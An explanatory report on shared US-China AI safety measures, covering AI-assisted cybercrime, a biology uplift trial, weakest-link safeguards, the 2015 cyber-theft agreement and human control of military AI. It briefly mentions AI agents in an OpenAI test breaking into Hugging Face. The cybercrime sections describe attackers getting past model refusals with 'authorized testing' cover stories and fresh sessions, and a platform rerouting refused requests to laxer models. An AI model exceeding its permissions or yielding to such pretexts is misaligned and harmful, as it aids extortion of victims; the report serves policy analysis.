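# Shared AI safety measures between the United States and China, and the role of US allies

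## Rogue actors, and why one country's safeguards are not enough

The United States and China compete over artificial intelligence, but they also share some of its dangers. Kyle Chan points out in *AI risks from non-state actors* that companies in the two countries develop and run the great majority of the world's top AI models. A criminal gang or terrorist cell can use a system from either country to harm people in both. Shared AI safety measures are steps that the two governments take, together or in parallel, to make such harm less likely. They include common rules on what models may answer, warnings between the two governments, and checks on who can buy dangerous materials. US allies are involved because some make the chips and machines that AI depends on, some test models, and many have companies among the victims.

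The idea has some official backing. In May 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), from GCSP, a security-policy centre in Geneva, reads the remark as a sign of wider convergence. Two months earlier, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (鲁, 肖 and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua University in Beijing, had warned that misuse by terrorist organizations and transnational crime groups would seriously endanger international peace and security. Americans may also have a stake in how well Chinese factories withstand hackers. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites two other scholars' argument that a cyberattack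 that shut down much of China's manufacturing would have global effects like those of the COVID pandemic.

### What the terms cover

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, so last year's frontier model may be ordinary today. Regulators who want a more precise definition rely mainly on the amount of computation used in training. GCSP reports that South Korea's AI law and a Chinese standards framework both use a marker near 10²⁶ floating-point operations (the basic calculations of training), and the Korean law also has criteria for capability and social impact. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Nobody can recall it after release, according to the International AI Safety Report, as quoted by China Daily.

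A non-state actor is a person or group that does not act for any government. The term "rogue actor" covers non-state actors who would use AI to cause serious harm, as well as states outside normal restraints that would do the same.

Public discussion often mixes up three dangers that call for different remedies. The first is misuse by non-state actors, which both governments have roughly the same interest in stopping. The second is attacks by states, where one of the two governments may be the attacker. The third is unauthorized action by AI agents, which are programs that carry out a chain of tasks on a computer with little supervision. In July 2026, for example, agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. CISS, the Tsinghua centre that published the Chinese collection, has suggested organizing the talks around misuse by non-state actors, malfunction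 of advanced systems and "systemic risks". That list leaves out attacks by states, which is probably why two rival governments could agree to talk about it.

Real cases are not always easy to classify as the work of rogue actors or states. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from the American company that makes the Claude models, describes Chinese-speaking operators who ran what it calls a sustained espionage operation. Two of the operators were undergraduates. The report also covers a Russian campaign against Ukrainian and European governments that Anthropic links to a known state espionage group. The rest of this section does not use either case as evidence about rogue actors.

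### Criminals with coding agents

The record on cybercrime has grown quickly since mid-2025, but it consists of individual cases rather than measurements, and most come from companies that sell AI or security products. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes one of the first large cases, which it calls "vibe hacking". An attacker used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, for nearly every step of an extortion campaign against at least 17 organizations. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI coding assistant helped attacker breach, extort 17 distinct organizations* (2025) reports that the attacker loaded a file of standing instructions with a cover story about authorized security testing. The agent then searched for vulnerable systems, helped break into them, sorted the stolen data and analysed the victims' finances to set the ransom. The attacker threatened to publish the data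 rather than encrypting the victims' systems.

By 2026 the scale had increased. Anthropic's 2026 report covers accounts the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026, including several belonging to suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion collective. One of them broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same operation copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 corporate systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A lone French-speaking activist took some 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a campaign-management platform, and ran the whole month-long operation on stolen access keys. Anthropic chose these cases as the most notable and novel it had seen, so they don't show how common such misuse is.

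Outsiders have been able to check a few cases. The Israeli security firm Gambit found a server that a ransomware gang called Aur0ra had left exposed. It held 28 chat sessions between the hackers and the coding agent of Cursor, a programming tool. Satter (2026) reviewed part of the logs for Reuters in *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies* and identified six of the seven victims, in Belgium, Germany, Scotland, Italy, Argentina and Louisiana. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seven arrested for using generative AI to hack 90 organizations* reports that South Korean police arrested seven people over break-ins at about 90 organizations and the theft of 8.2 million records.

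It is harder to say how much of this the AI caused. Gambit's director of threat intelligence guessed that Cursor made the Aur0ra hackers "30, 40, 50 percent faster", but Reuters could not establish how much the agent had contributed to the break-ins. The Korean campaign began in September 2025, but its alleged ringleader reportedly took up AI in earnest only in August 2026, when the operation grew sharply. The group demanded about $272,000 in all. By contrast, at least 28 companies had paid more than $40.5 million to a gang that Ukrainian prosecutors and the FBI exposed in November 2026, and that gang relied mainly on impersonating IT support staff. LB.ua's *В Україні викрили міжнародне хакерське угруповання яке отримало понад 40 млн доларів* (2026) mentions only one use of AI, to automate phone calls.

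Claims of full automation need the same care. A person chose the victim, set up the infrastructure and found the first credentials for the JadePuffer ransomware operation, ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* reports, although the security firm Sysdig announced in July 2026 that a language model had run it end to end. The model also bungled the extortion. It encrypted the database with a random key that would have left the victim unable to recover the data even after paying, and the payment address in its ransom note looks like a stock example from online tutorials. Bitdefender, another security firm, inferred that AI was involved in a September attack on a group of British schools from the timing of the commands, since complete rewrites arrived as fast as small corrections. That reasoning, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid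 Tactics in UK School Estate Compromise* (2026), is plausible but indirect. In October, a platform with 44 AI agents ran a standard search for weaknesses on at least 19 organizations, at least 16 of them in Japan. Yet a Microsoft policy director told NDTV, for *Hackers Used 44 AI Agents To Automate Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, that AI is still not a better hacker than the best human.

The cases are therefore better evidence that AI increases the speed and reach of attacks than that it creates new kinds of attack. One exception is the French-speaking activist, who used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented WordPress flaw that worked on at least four sites. For policy, which model the attackers used may matter more. The Aur0ra hackers' agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was well behind the frontier by then. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest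 models, Fable and Mythos, so safeguards that covered only the newest systems would have missed these crimes.

### What the biology evidence shows

In biology, the worry is that a chatbot could coach an unskilled person through making a virus. The best test so far is a randomized trial described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 and included 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They were randomly assigned to two groups: 76 used only the internet, and 77 also used the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. Everyone worked alone in a real laboratory, for up to 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that model how to build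 a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was whether volunteers completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 AI users did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 others (6.6%), and the difference was not significant (P = 0.759). AI users did somewhat better at growing cells, 68.8% against 55.3%, and tended to get further through each procedure before stalling. A later statistical analysis of the pooled data estimated their success rate on a typical task at about 1.4 times that of the others, but the 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 ranges from some harm to a large gain. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, and the AI models often supplied wrong DNA sequences for the assembly task.

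This result is only partly reassuring. So few people finished that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of roughly 19% and 40%. They also supplied the materials, so nobody had to get an order past a DNA supplier's screening. They warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. The largest limit is that the trial covered models from mid-2025, and Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that it could no longer give the assurance about its current models that it had given about those older ones.

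Anthropic also published five biological cases from its own service, including work on bird flu and the chikungunya virus. The people involved were working scientists, several of them on state-supported programmes, and the company does not assert that they meant harm, so the cases are not evidence about terrorists. They are relevant here because a platform serving dozens of life scientists automatically switched to a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Its developers later wrote a test that failed whenever a sensitive prompt reached Claude instead of a more permissive system.

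### Three kinds of shared protection

Chan calls it "safety arbitrage" when people with bad intentions seek out the least restrictive system in either country. Economists have studied the general problem for decades as a problem of public goods. These goods benefit everyone, including people who didn't pay for them, and one person's use leaves no less for others.

The usual assumption had been that the amount of a public good available to a community is the sum of what its members contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, added two other rules. If member *i* contributes *xᵢ*, the total *X* may be:

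- under summation, *X* = *x₁* + *x₂* + … + *xₙ*;
- under the weakest-link rule, *X* = the smallest *xᵢ*, as with a chain;
- under the best-shot rule, *X* = the largest *xᵢ*, where one success is enough for all.

Scott Barrett discussed the same differences among countries in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), with polio and asteroids among his examples. Polio survives as long as one country fails to eradicate it, while a single capable country could deflect an asteroid for everyone. Slowing climate change depends on the combined efforts of many countries.

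Denying attackers access to dangerous capabilities is a weakest-link problem because everyone's protection depends on the least careful participant. Safeguards in the two countries are already somewhat uneven. MacCarthy and Schonander cite an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models did.

Fixing software flaws is closer to a best-shot problem, because one party can find a flaw and publish a repair that everyone can use. But each user still has to install the repair, and JadePuffer got in through a flaw that was already known. A government may also prefer to keep a flaw secret to use for spying.

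Threat reports are more useful together because each adds information. In the Aur0ra case, Gambit had the chat logs, the Singaporean firm CloudSek counted at least 20 victims from the same server, and Reuters identified six. The Ukrainian case involved a network of more than 60 people across eight jurisdictions, which was more than one police force could easily follow. Chan proposes that the United States and China exchange such material, including example prompts and patterns of behaviour. US allies hold much of it because so many of the victims are theirs.

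Hirshleifer found that underprovision is milder under the weakest-link rule than under summation, and worse under best shot. This is because a member who slacks under the weakest-link rule lowers the total for himself too, whereas under best shot everyone can wait for someone else to act. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, by Harrison and Hirshleifer, reports the same ordering among people playing for stakes in sequence.

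That reassuring argument may not apply to AI, because it assumes that every member wants the good about equally and can supply it. A company that gains customers by refusing fewer requests, or that lacks the staff to test its models, can keep the minimum level of safeguards low without suffering the harm itself. Anomaly (2009), reviewing *Why Cooperate?*, draws a more practical lesson, that when the outcome depends on the weakest link, each country has a reason to help the others become able to do their part. For the United States, that would mean helping Chinese developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, which is politically awkward but follows from the same reasoning.

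### An attacker with five suppliers

Suppose an attacker asks five AI suppliers for the same forbidden help, once each, and their answers are independent. The attacker fails only if all five refuse, so the chance of success is 1 minus the product of the five refusal rates. The rates here are invented for illustration.

| Refusal rates | Chance that at least one supplier helps |
|---|---|
| All five at 95% | 23% |
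| Four at 95%, one at 20% | 84% |
| Four at 99%, one at 20% | 81% |
| Four at 95%, one at 50% | 59% |

Once one supplier is lax, the other four can cut their failure rate from 5% to 1% and reduce the attacker's chance of success by only three percentage points. Getting the lax supplier to refuse even half the time reduces it by 25 points. If four of the suppliers were American and the fifth Chinese, or the reverse, no domestic rule in the country with four suppliers could reduce the attacker's chance by as much.

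Assuming that an attacker tries each supplier only once understates the risk. The Aur0ra hackers met a handful of refusals and got around almost all of them by restarting the conversation and insisting that the hack was a test. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* (2026) describes a suspected ransomware operator who did the same with Claude Code in June 2026, claiming authorization in a new session after a refusal. If a single supplier refuses 95% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten independent tries succeeds is 40%.

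The table assumes that suppliers' safeguards fail independently, which leaves out some effects that raise an attacker's chance and others that lower it. The same cover story, that the work is an authorized exercise, turns up in case after case and against different companies' models. If suppliers share a blind spot, they tend to fail on the same requests. In the extreme case, where five suppliers each block 95% of attempts and any request that fools one fools them all, the attacker's chance is 5% rather than 23%, but the few attackers with the right story get past every supplier. An attacker who learns from each refusal has a better chance than the table shows. If suppliers warn one another about a banned customer, that customer's second attempt is harder than the first, so pooled reports can make up for some of a weak supplier's failures.

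The table also doesn't distinguish between more and less useful help. In Anthropic's bird flu case, the classifiers on the stronger models led the researcher to use two of the company's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. A strict supplier with a much better model therefore still limits the help a rogue actor can get, even when a lax supplier exists. How much it does so depends on how far behind the lax supplier's model is.

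## The 2015 agreement against commercial cyber theft

On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither of their governments would hack into companies to steal secrets to benefit its own country's firms. The agreement dealt mainly with theft by states, so it is only a partial guide to handling criminals or terrorists who use AI. It is still a useful precedent because a private security company counted Chinese break-ins for more than two years before the agreement and continued afterwards, which allows a comparison of the two periods.

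### The promise and its gaps

The United States had long accused Chinese state-backed hackers of stealing business secrets worth hundreds of billions of dollars. As Burke explains in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm* (2021), Washington considered spying for national security acceptable and objected only to spying for commercial gain. Xi was the first Chinese leader to recognize that distinction.

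Xi made the concession under pressure. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by the American security company FireEye, describes the events that led up to it. In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers, the first time it had charged foreign government personnel with commercial hacking. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on people and organizations behind serious cyberattacks. By September newspapers were reporting that his officials were preparing such sanctions against Chinese companies. On 16 September Obama called the alleged theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*. In his Fortune column, *Data Sheet*, Hackett (2016) recalled having dismissed the deal as a photo opportunity that let Xi save face on his first state visit.

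The White House fact sheet *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (2015) lists the terms. The two governments agreed that neither would "conduct or knowingly support" cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property, including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". They also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity and to cooperate in investigating cybercrime that came from their territory. This second commitment is the part of the agreement most relevant to the problem of rogue actors, but FireEye's figures don't measure whether either side kept it.

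The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage. Burke notes that neither president said so in public or explained where commercial spying ended and security spying began. In the White House transcript *The President’s News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), the interpreter's version of Xi's statement lacks the condition about commercial advantage that Obama's statement and the written terms both include.

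This wording made a breach hard to prove. An accuser would have to show that the hackers were in China, that the government had directed or knowingly supported them, that they had taken business information, and that the purpose was to help companies. A security firm can often establish where the hackers were and what they took. FireEye found government direction much harder to establish, because the groups it watched included soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals. Purpose was no easier to establish, because stolen files on navigation technology could be as useful to an army as to a company. According to Obama, Xi said he could not guarantee the behaviour of every one of 1.3 billion people. Obama accepted this but wanted Xi to show that the Chinese government was not sponsoring the thefts.

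The two governments also set up a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime, which would meet twice a year to review how promptly and how well each side answered the other's requests for help. The dialogue included a hotline for disputes over those requests. The fact sheet did not make the dialogue responsible for judging whether either government had kept its promise on theft, and it set no penalty for breaking that promise. Obama told reporters that he could still impose sanctions, separately from the agreement, for past or future hacking.

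NDTV reported in June 2016 that the dialogue's second round had just ended and that China had sent senior leaders even though the US Secretary of Homeland Security had pulled out after the Orlando shootings. A third round followed in December 2016. Under President Trump, a new dialogue on law enforcement and cybersecurity replaced the earlier one in October 2017.

### Counting the break-ins

FireEye published its count in June 2016, nine months after the summit. It examined activity since early 2013 by 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China or serving Chinese state interests. It counted a "network compromise" whenever a group entered a victim's network remotely. The data came from breach investigations, client networks that the company monitored, and its security products. They contained 262 compromises, 182 in the United States and 80 in 25 other countries and territories.

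The monthly count fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). A FireEye analyst told FCW that 13 groups had broken into American, European and Japanese companies since September 2015, whereas researchers had tracked some 60 to 70 Chinese groups in 2013. But the decline began in earnest in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. Sanger (2016) wrote in *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds* that American intelligence officials largely agreed with FireEye's account.

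FireEye's numbers are best treated as approximate, because the company could see only what its clients and products exposed, and it acknowledged that its view varied by region. Its monthly graph shows the compromises active in each month, so one that lasted six months presumably appears six times. The blog emptywheel complained that the report did not break down where the decline had occurred. It added that the figures might rise later, when companies called FireEye in over hacks that had begun months or years earlier. Late discovery would mostly affect the last part of the graph, though, so it is a weaker explanation for a fall that started two years before publication. FireEye also sold protection against these break-ins, so it had no obvious commercial reason to report fewer of them.

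The break-ins continued after the agreement. In April and May 2016, three groups broke into the networks of four firms that made semiconductors or the chemicals used to produce them, although FireEye did not see any data being taken. From August 2015 to March 2016, another group had access to the network of an American technology company, where it collected files on navigation software. Some of these intrusions might have broken the agreement, while others might have been spying that it permitted. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) quoted security executives and government advisers who thought China appeared to be complying. But in the version NDTV carried, a senior US official told Reuters that the government was "still doing an assessment".

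### Why the numbers fell

The decline began a year before the agreement, so the agreement cannot have started it. The agreement may have kept the numbers low afterwards, but they had already been falling for so long that its effect would be hard to see. The numbers dropped again just before Xi's visit. FireEye suggested that Beijing might have arranged this drop to avoid embarrassment during the summit. It would also be consistent with an attempt to head off sanctions.

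American pressure fits the timing better. The indictments came in May 2014, just before the decline began. The sanctions order and the threats to use it came more than ten months later, so they can only have added to a decline already under way. FireEye's Kevin Mandia credited the threat of sanctions along with other causes, saying "they all contributed to a positive result".

Changes inside China could explain the timing of the start of the decline about equally well. Since 2012 Xi had been cracking down on parts of the government and the military that used state resources for their own ends, and in February 2014 he took personal charge of a new leading group on internet security. Military hackers who had been stealing on the side would have had less freedom to continue. The formal military reorganization is a weaker explanation because China did not create the Strategic Support Force, which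 brought its cyber units together, until 31 December 2015.

A move to stealthier methods could have produced the same graph without any restraint. FireEye looked for a coordinated change in technique but found none. One group used the same tools against chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States from mid-2014 to June 2016. Another replaced its tools after a report exposed one of them in late 2014, and some of the new ones were built to avoid detection. This suggests that stealth was not the whole explanation, but FireEye could study technique only among hackers it had detected.

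Detected break-ins probably fell partly because there were fewer actual break-ins. American pressure and Xi's domestic campaign probably both contributed, but both had started by mid-2014, so their effects cannot be separated using the count. FireEye itself called the agreement "one point amongst dramatic changes" that had been going on for years.

### The later findings

By March 2018 the US government no longer accepted that China was complying. A presidential memorandum in the Federal Register (2018) cited, as one of several grounds for tariffs, a finding that China "conducts and supports" intrusions into American companies' networks and theft from them. The finding came from an investigation under Section 301, the part of US trade law that deals with unfair foreign practices. Inside Cybersecurity later reported that the State Department cited the same finding and was still "closely monitoring"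 China's adherence to the 2015 commitments.

The finding describes Chinese conduct but, unlike FireEye's study, does not count break-ins over time. It is therefore weaker evidence of how theft changed, and the two cannot be combined to show how far theft recovered or whether it had ever really stopped. The administration was also making a case for tariffs. The memorandum linked the stolen information to both China's military modernization and its economic development, two purposes that the 2015 agreement had treated separately.

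Burke offers several explanations for the breakdown. China may never have meant to keep the promise for long, or Xi may have seen it as a personal commitment to Obama that ended when Trump took office. Beijing may also have counted the theft of technology that has both civilian and military uses as security spying, which the agreement allowed, in which case Chinese officials could have gone on stealing such technology while believing they were keeping their word. Burke thinks the Trump administration made this easier when it began to treat economic security as part of national security.

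### How the allies came in

The allies had good reason to want the same promise. Britain, Japan and Canada had the most break-ins in FireEye's data after the United States. One group that had attacked several American organizations up to 2014 apparently stopped doing so, but between 2015 and March 2016 it broke into organizations in Taiwan, India and Japan. A single group doesn't establish a pattern, but this case shows how a promise made only to the United States could leave other countries exposed.

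Britain obtained its own version in October 2015, during Xi's state visit to London. In November the leaders of the G20, the group of major economies, adopted a similar rule at Antalya in Turkey. Their text closely follows the American one. It drops the word "knowingly", which widens the rule, but says that no country "should" support such theft, whereas the original said that neither government "will". Burke argues that the order of events was important because the agreement with Washington made it much easier to bring China into the G20 rule. Without China, the rule would have left out the source of, by some estimates, over half of the world's state-sponsored economic espionage. Australia reached its own agreement with China in April 2017, and Canada did so in June.

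These copies of the agreement gave each ally a Chinese promise that it could invoke in its own name, but no new way to detect theft. Britain and Australia invoked theirs in December 2018, when they joined the United States in blaming a group linked to China's Ministry of State Security for breaking into companies that manage other firms' computer systems. Britain cited the commitment China had made to it in 2015, and Australia cited its 2017 agreement with China. China could no longer treat the complaint as purely American, although there is little sign that this changed its behaviour.

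The largest joint accusation came on 19 July 2021, after hackers had used previously unknown flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server, to break into organizations around the world. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, the European Union and NATO issued statements. The United States blamed hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security, while the EU said only that the activity had come from Chinese territory, and NATO acknowledged the accusations that some of its members had made. China denied responsibility.

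The attribution did little to help detect the hack, since Microsoft had disclosed the flaws and blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group more than four months earlier. It added mostly diplomatic pressure. On the day of the attribution, the United States announced criminal charges against four Chinese nationals over a separate hacking campaign, but the allies imposed no joint sanctions. The Exchange case was a poor test of the 2015 promise, because breaking into email servers on that scale can serve ordinary spying as easily as commercial theft.

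### What carries over to AI

Obama insisted that the United States did not hack for commercial gain, so the 2015 promise did not require him to give anything up. It also let China keep spying for security purposes. A narrow AI promise could work in the same way if it covered something that neither government wants, such as a company in either country helping terrorists make a biological weapon. The 2015 text was weak because it depended on the intent behind the hacking. An AI agreement would be easier to check if it depended on conduct that outsiders can observe, such as whether a model refuses a defined class of requests.

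In 2015, a company with access to victims' networks detected the intrusions. AI-enabled crime can leave similar traces, such as the chat logs that Gambit found on the Aur0ra gang's server, but a secret effort to train a more powerful model has no victims to report it. This difficulty underlies *AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary that the American think tank R Street published shortly before the Trump-Xi summit of May 2026. It argues that nobody could tell a compliant AI research programme from one in breach, so a formal limit would hold back only the side that honoured it. Its main example is the Soviet Union, which built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history after signing the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. R Street therefore favours continued talks and crisis channels without binding commitments.

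That objection is strong against limits on AI development, which would need technical verification that the 2015 accord never attempted, but weaker against a ban on conduct that the United States already avoids. American companies lost secrets when China, by Washington's account, broke the 2015 promise, but the US government had not given up any practice of its own in return.

The evidence that penalties reduced Chinese hacking is suggestive at best, because the hacking fell while American pressure and Xi's domestic campaign were both under way. The form of the penalty may also have mattered. The sanctions threatened in 2015 targeted those who hacked or profited from the hacking, and Beijing could hope to avoid them by reining in the hackers. The 2018 tariffs responded to several complaints, so ending the hacking alone would probably not have removed them.

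## Human control of nuclear weapons and military decisions

The United States and China have also discussed how their own armed forces should use AI. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Donald Trump and Xi agreed that humans must take part in all major military decisions. These promises belong with the other shared measures, even though they don't concern criminals or terrorists, because a war started by a machine's error would hurt both countries, whichever one made the error.

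### Geneva, May 2024

The talks grew out of a meeting between Biden and Xi in Woodside, California, in November 2023. The Los Angeles Times reported in May 2026 that Xi and his foreign minister had seemed serious at the meeting about an emergency hotline for AI. The two sides authorized further talks in Switzerland.

Those talks took place in Geneva the following May. The United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the large American delegation arrived with high hopes but was soon disappointed. The Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls, which Beijing saw as an attempt to hold China back.

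Former American officials explain this differently. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. He also thinks they found loss of control rather abstract, because it seemed remote from how China was using AI. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts the Chinese were so uninterested in the most advanced AI or so unaware of its risks. He points out that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely, and he doesn't believe China fell behind by choice.

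If Sullivan is right, Chinese officials could change their minds in later talks once the danger looked real. The Los Angeles Times describes alarm in both capitals in spring 2026 over Mythos, Anthropic's powerful new model. If Remler is right, they may have understood the danger well enough in Geneva but preferred to bargain over chips, and a more frightening model would not necessarily change that. Both men served under Biden, and the Chinese participants may remember Geneva differently.

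### Lima, November 2024

Six months after Geneva, Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This commitment is narrow because it doesn't cover the steps leading up to the decision. An AI system could still sort radar and satellite data, estimate whether an attack was under way and draw up options for a response. If a president launched missiles because of a false warning from such a system, the launch would still comply with the Lima commitment because a human had made the decision.

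Loose descriptions make the Lima commitment sound larger than it is. The Los Angeles Times, for example, describes an accord to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. That term usually means the whole system that detects an attack, informs the leaders and carries their orders to the forces, so keeping AI out of it would be a much bigger step than the Lima commitment. The commitment also doesn't cover conventional weapons, define "human control" or give either government a way to check on the other.

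The agreement was probably possible because it was narrow. Neither president had to give up a weapon or slow the development of a model, and the subject had little to do with chips. Sullivan called the result "a breaking of the seal that we could actually do something on AI". He urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but they didn't seem particularly interested. In May 2026 he said that this had changed only in the previous few weeks.

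### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump was still resisting limits on AI that September. On the day Xi visited the White House, Trump wrote on social media that he wanted to leave "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI, "exactly where it is". Xi called during the visit for AI development to remain "always under human control", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026).

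The two presidents met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the summit of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes his remarks. He called the understanding very important and described it in three slightly different ways.

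Xinhua, China's state news agency, gave a more general account in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In it, Xi says that the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and keep AI under human control. Xinhua presents this as Xi's own remark and doesn't mention military decisions. The only agreement it reports is that the two sides will draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

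| Speaker and occasion | Wording | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nuclear use only |
| Xi, Washington, September 2026 | Development of AI "always under human control" | All AI, but no particular decision |
| Xi, Shenzhen, November 2026 | "ensure that AI always remains under human control" | All AI, but no particular decision |
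| Bessent, CNBC, November 2026 | Humans "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Every military decision made by AI |
| Bessent, same interview | SI not "autonomous for major military actions" | Major actions only |
| Bessent, same interview | "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | The launch of major operations |

No written statement released after the talks contained the commitment, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Frudd (2026) reports in the Epoch Times article *Bessent* that the White House did not respond to a request for further comment before publication.

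Bessent may have been describing a private understanding that Beijing chose not to publish, or he may have made Xi's usual line about human control sound more specific than it was. He was probably in a position to know, since UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*, a report from Taiwan, lists him among the officials who accompanied Trump to the talks. Xinhua's silence about such an understanding proves little, because its English readout also omits Trump's proposal for closer cooperation on super intelligence, which appears in the longer Chinese version. But Xi had used almost the same general phrase about human control in September, so his words in Shenzhen are weak evidence of a new military commitment.

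Trump's remarks don't settle the question. He told NBC that he and Xi thought some minimal guardrails would be good, but when asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, HuffPost Greece reported. On 20 November he announced that the two countries would create "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of their content or timing.

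The leaders did put other promises in writing on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen talks. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) describes a four-point declaration that the American, Chinese and Russian governments published in similar versions after Trump and Xi met Vladimir Putin. The three leaders affirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The other points covered reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials. The declaration contains nothing about AI, although a line on human control of nuclear launches would have fitted beside the one on nuclear war. Perhaps Trump and Xi had no agreed wording, or did not want to negotiate one with Russia.

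UDN names foreign-policy, finance and trade officials at the Trump-Xi talks but no defence official from either country. The list may be incomplete, and both presidents command their own armed forces, but the people who would have to turn the understanding into military orders may not have heard it discussed.

### What counts as a human decision

In Bessent's broadest version, the machine makes the decision and a human is "involved". An officer who presses a button to approve a machine's recommendation would meet that standard. To actually make the decision, the officer would also need information from outside the system, time to weigh it and the authority to refuse.

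In a hypothetical example, a targeting system proposes 240 strikes in an eight-hour shift, and one officer must approve each of them, which allows two minutes per strike. Of these proposals, 5%, or 12, are mistaken. The officer would catch three-quarters of the mistakes with enough time to check, but catches only a quarter of them in two minutes. The rush therefore raises the number of mistaken strikes from three to nine, even though a human approves every strike in both cases.

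Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA about a similar danger. He said that without clear rules on which decisions humans must make, commanders under the pressure of war could come to rely on machine recommendations. He added that China's military has sought to use AI to decide and act faster than its adversaries. A military that wants to be faster has a reason to spend less time on human review, and its opponent then has a reason to do the same.

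Bessent's statement about launching operations would allow even more. For example, a general could approve an operation on Monday, and drones could then choose their own targets until Friday with no human involved in any of the strikes.

Bessent also didn't explain what makes a military action "major". An invasion or a nuclear strike would qualify under any sensible definition. For other actions, size is a poor guide because a small one can start a large war. Shooting down one aircraft near Taiwan, or disabling a satellite that the other side relies on to detect missiles, would be a minor operation by most measures. A definition based on likely consequences would cover both, but someone would have to judge those consequences in advance, perhaps within seconds. Requiring human approval for every use of force would avoid that problem but rule out ship defences that fire automatically at incoming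 missiles, which navies would be very reluctant to give up.

Liao thinks there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start, escalate or prolong a war. American and Chinese officers could go through such scenarios together without revealing how their own systems work, and they would at least learn whether they mean the same thing by "major".

### The value of saying it

The two presidents arguably promised only what they would have done anyway. Neither has an obvious reason to let a computer start a war, and Bessent said that the commitment had nothing to do with the competition over AI. There is also little sign that the commitment has changed military plans. On 30 September, seven weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones, according to Frudd. Two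 Senate bills to preserve human accountability and judgment as the military adopts AI have not passed. The Shenzhen understanding requires so little that the new command could comply fully as long as a person approved its major operations.

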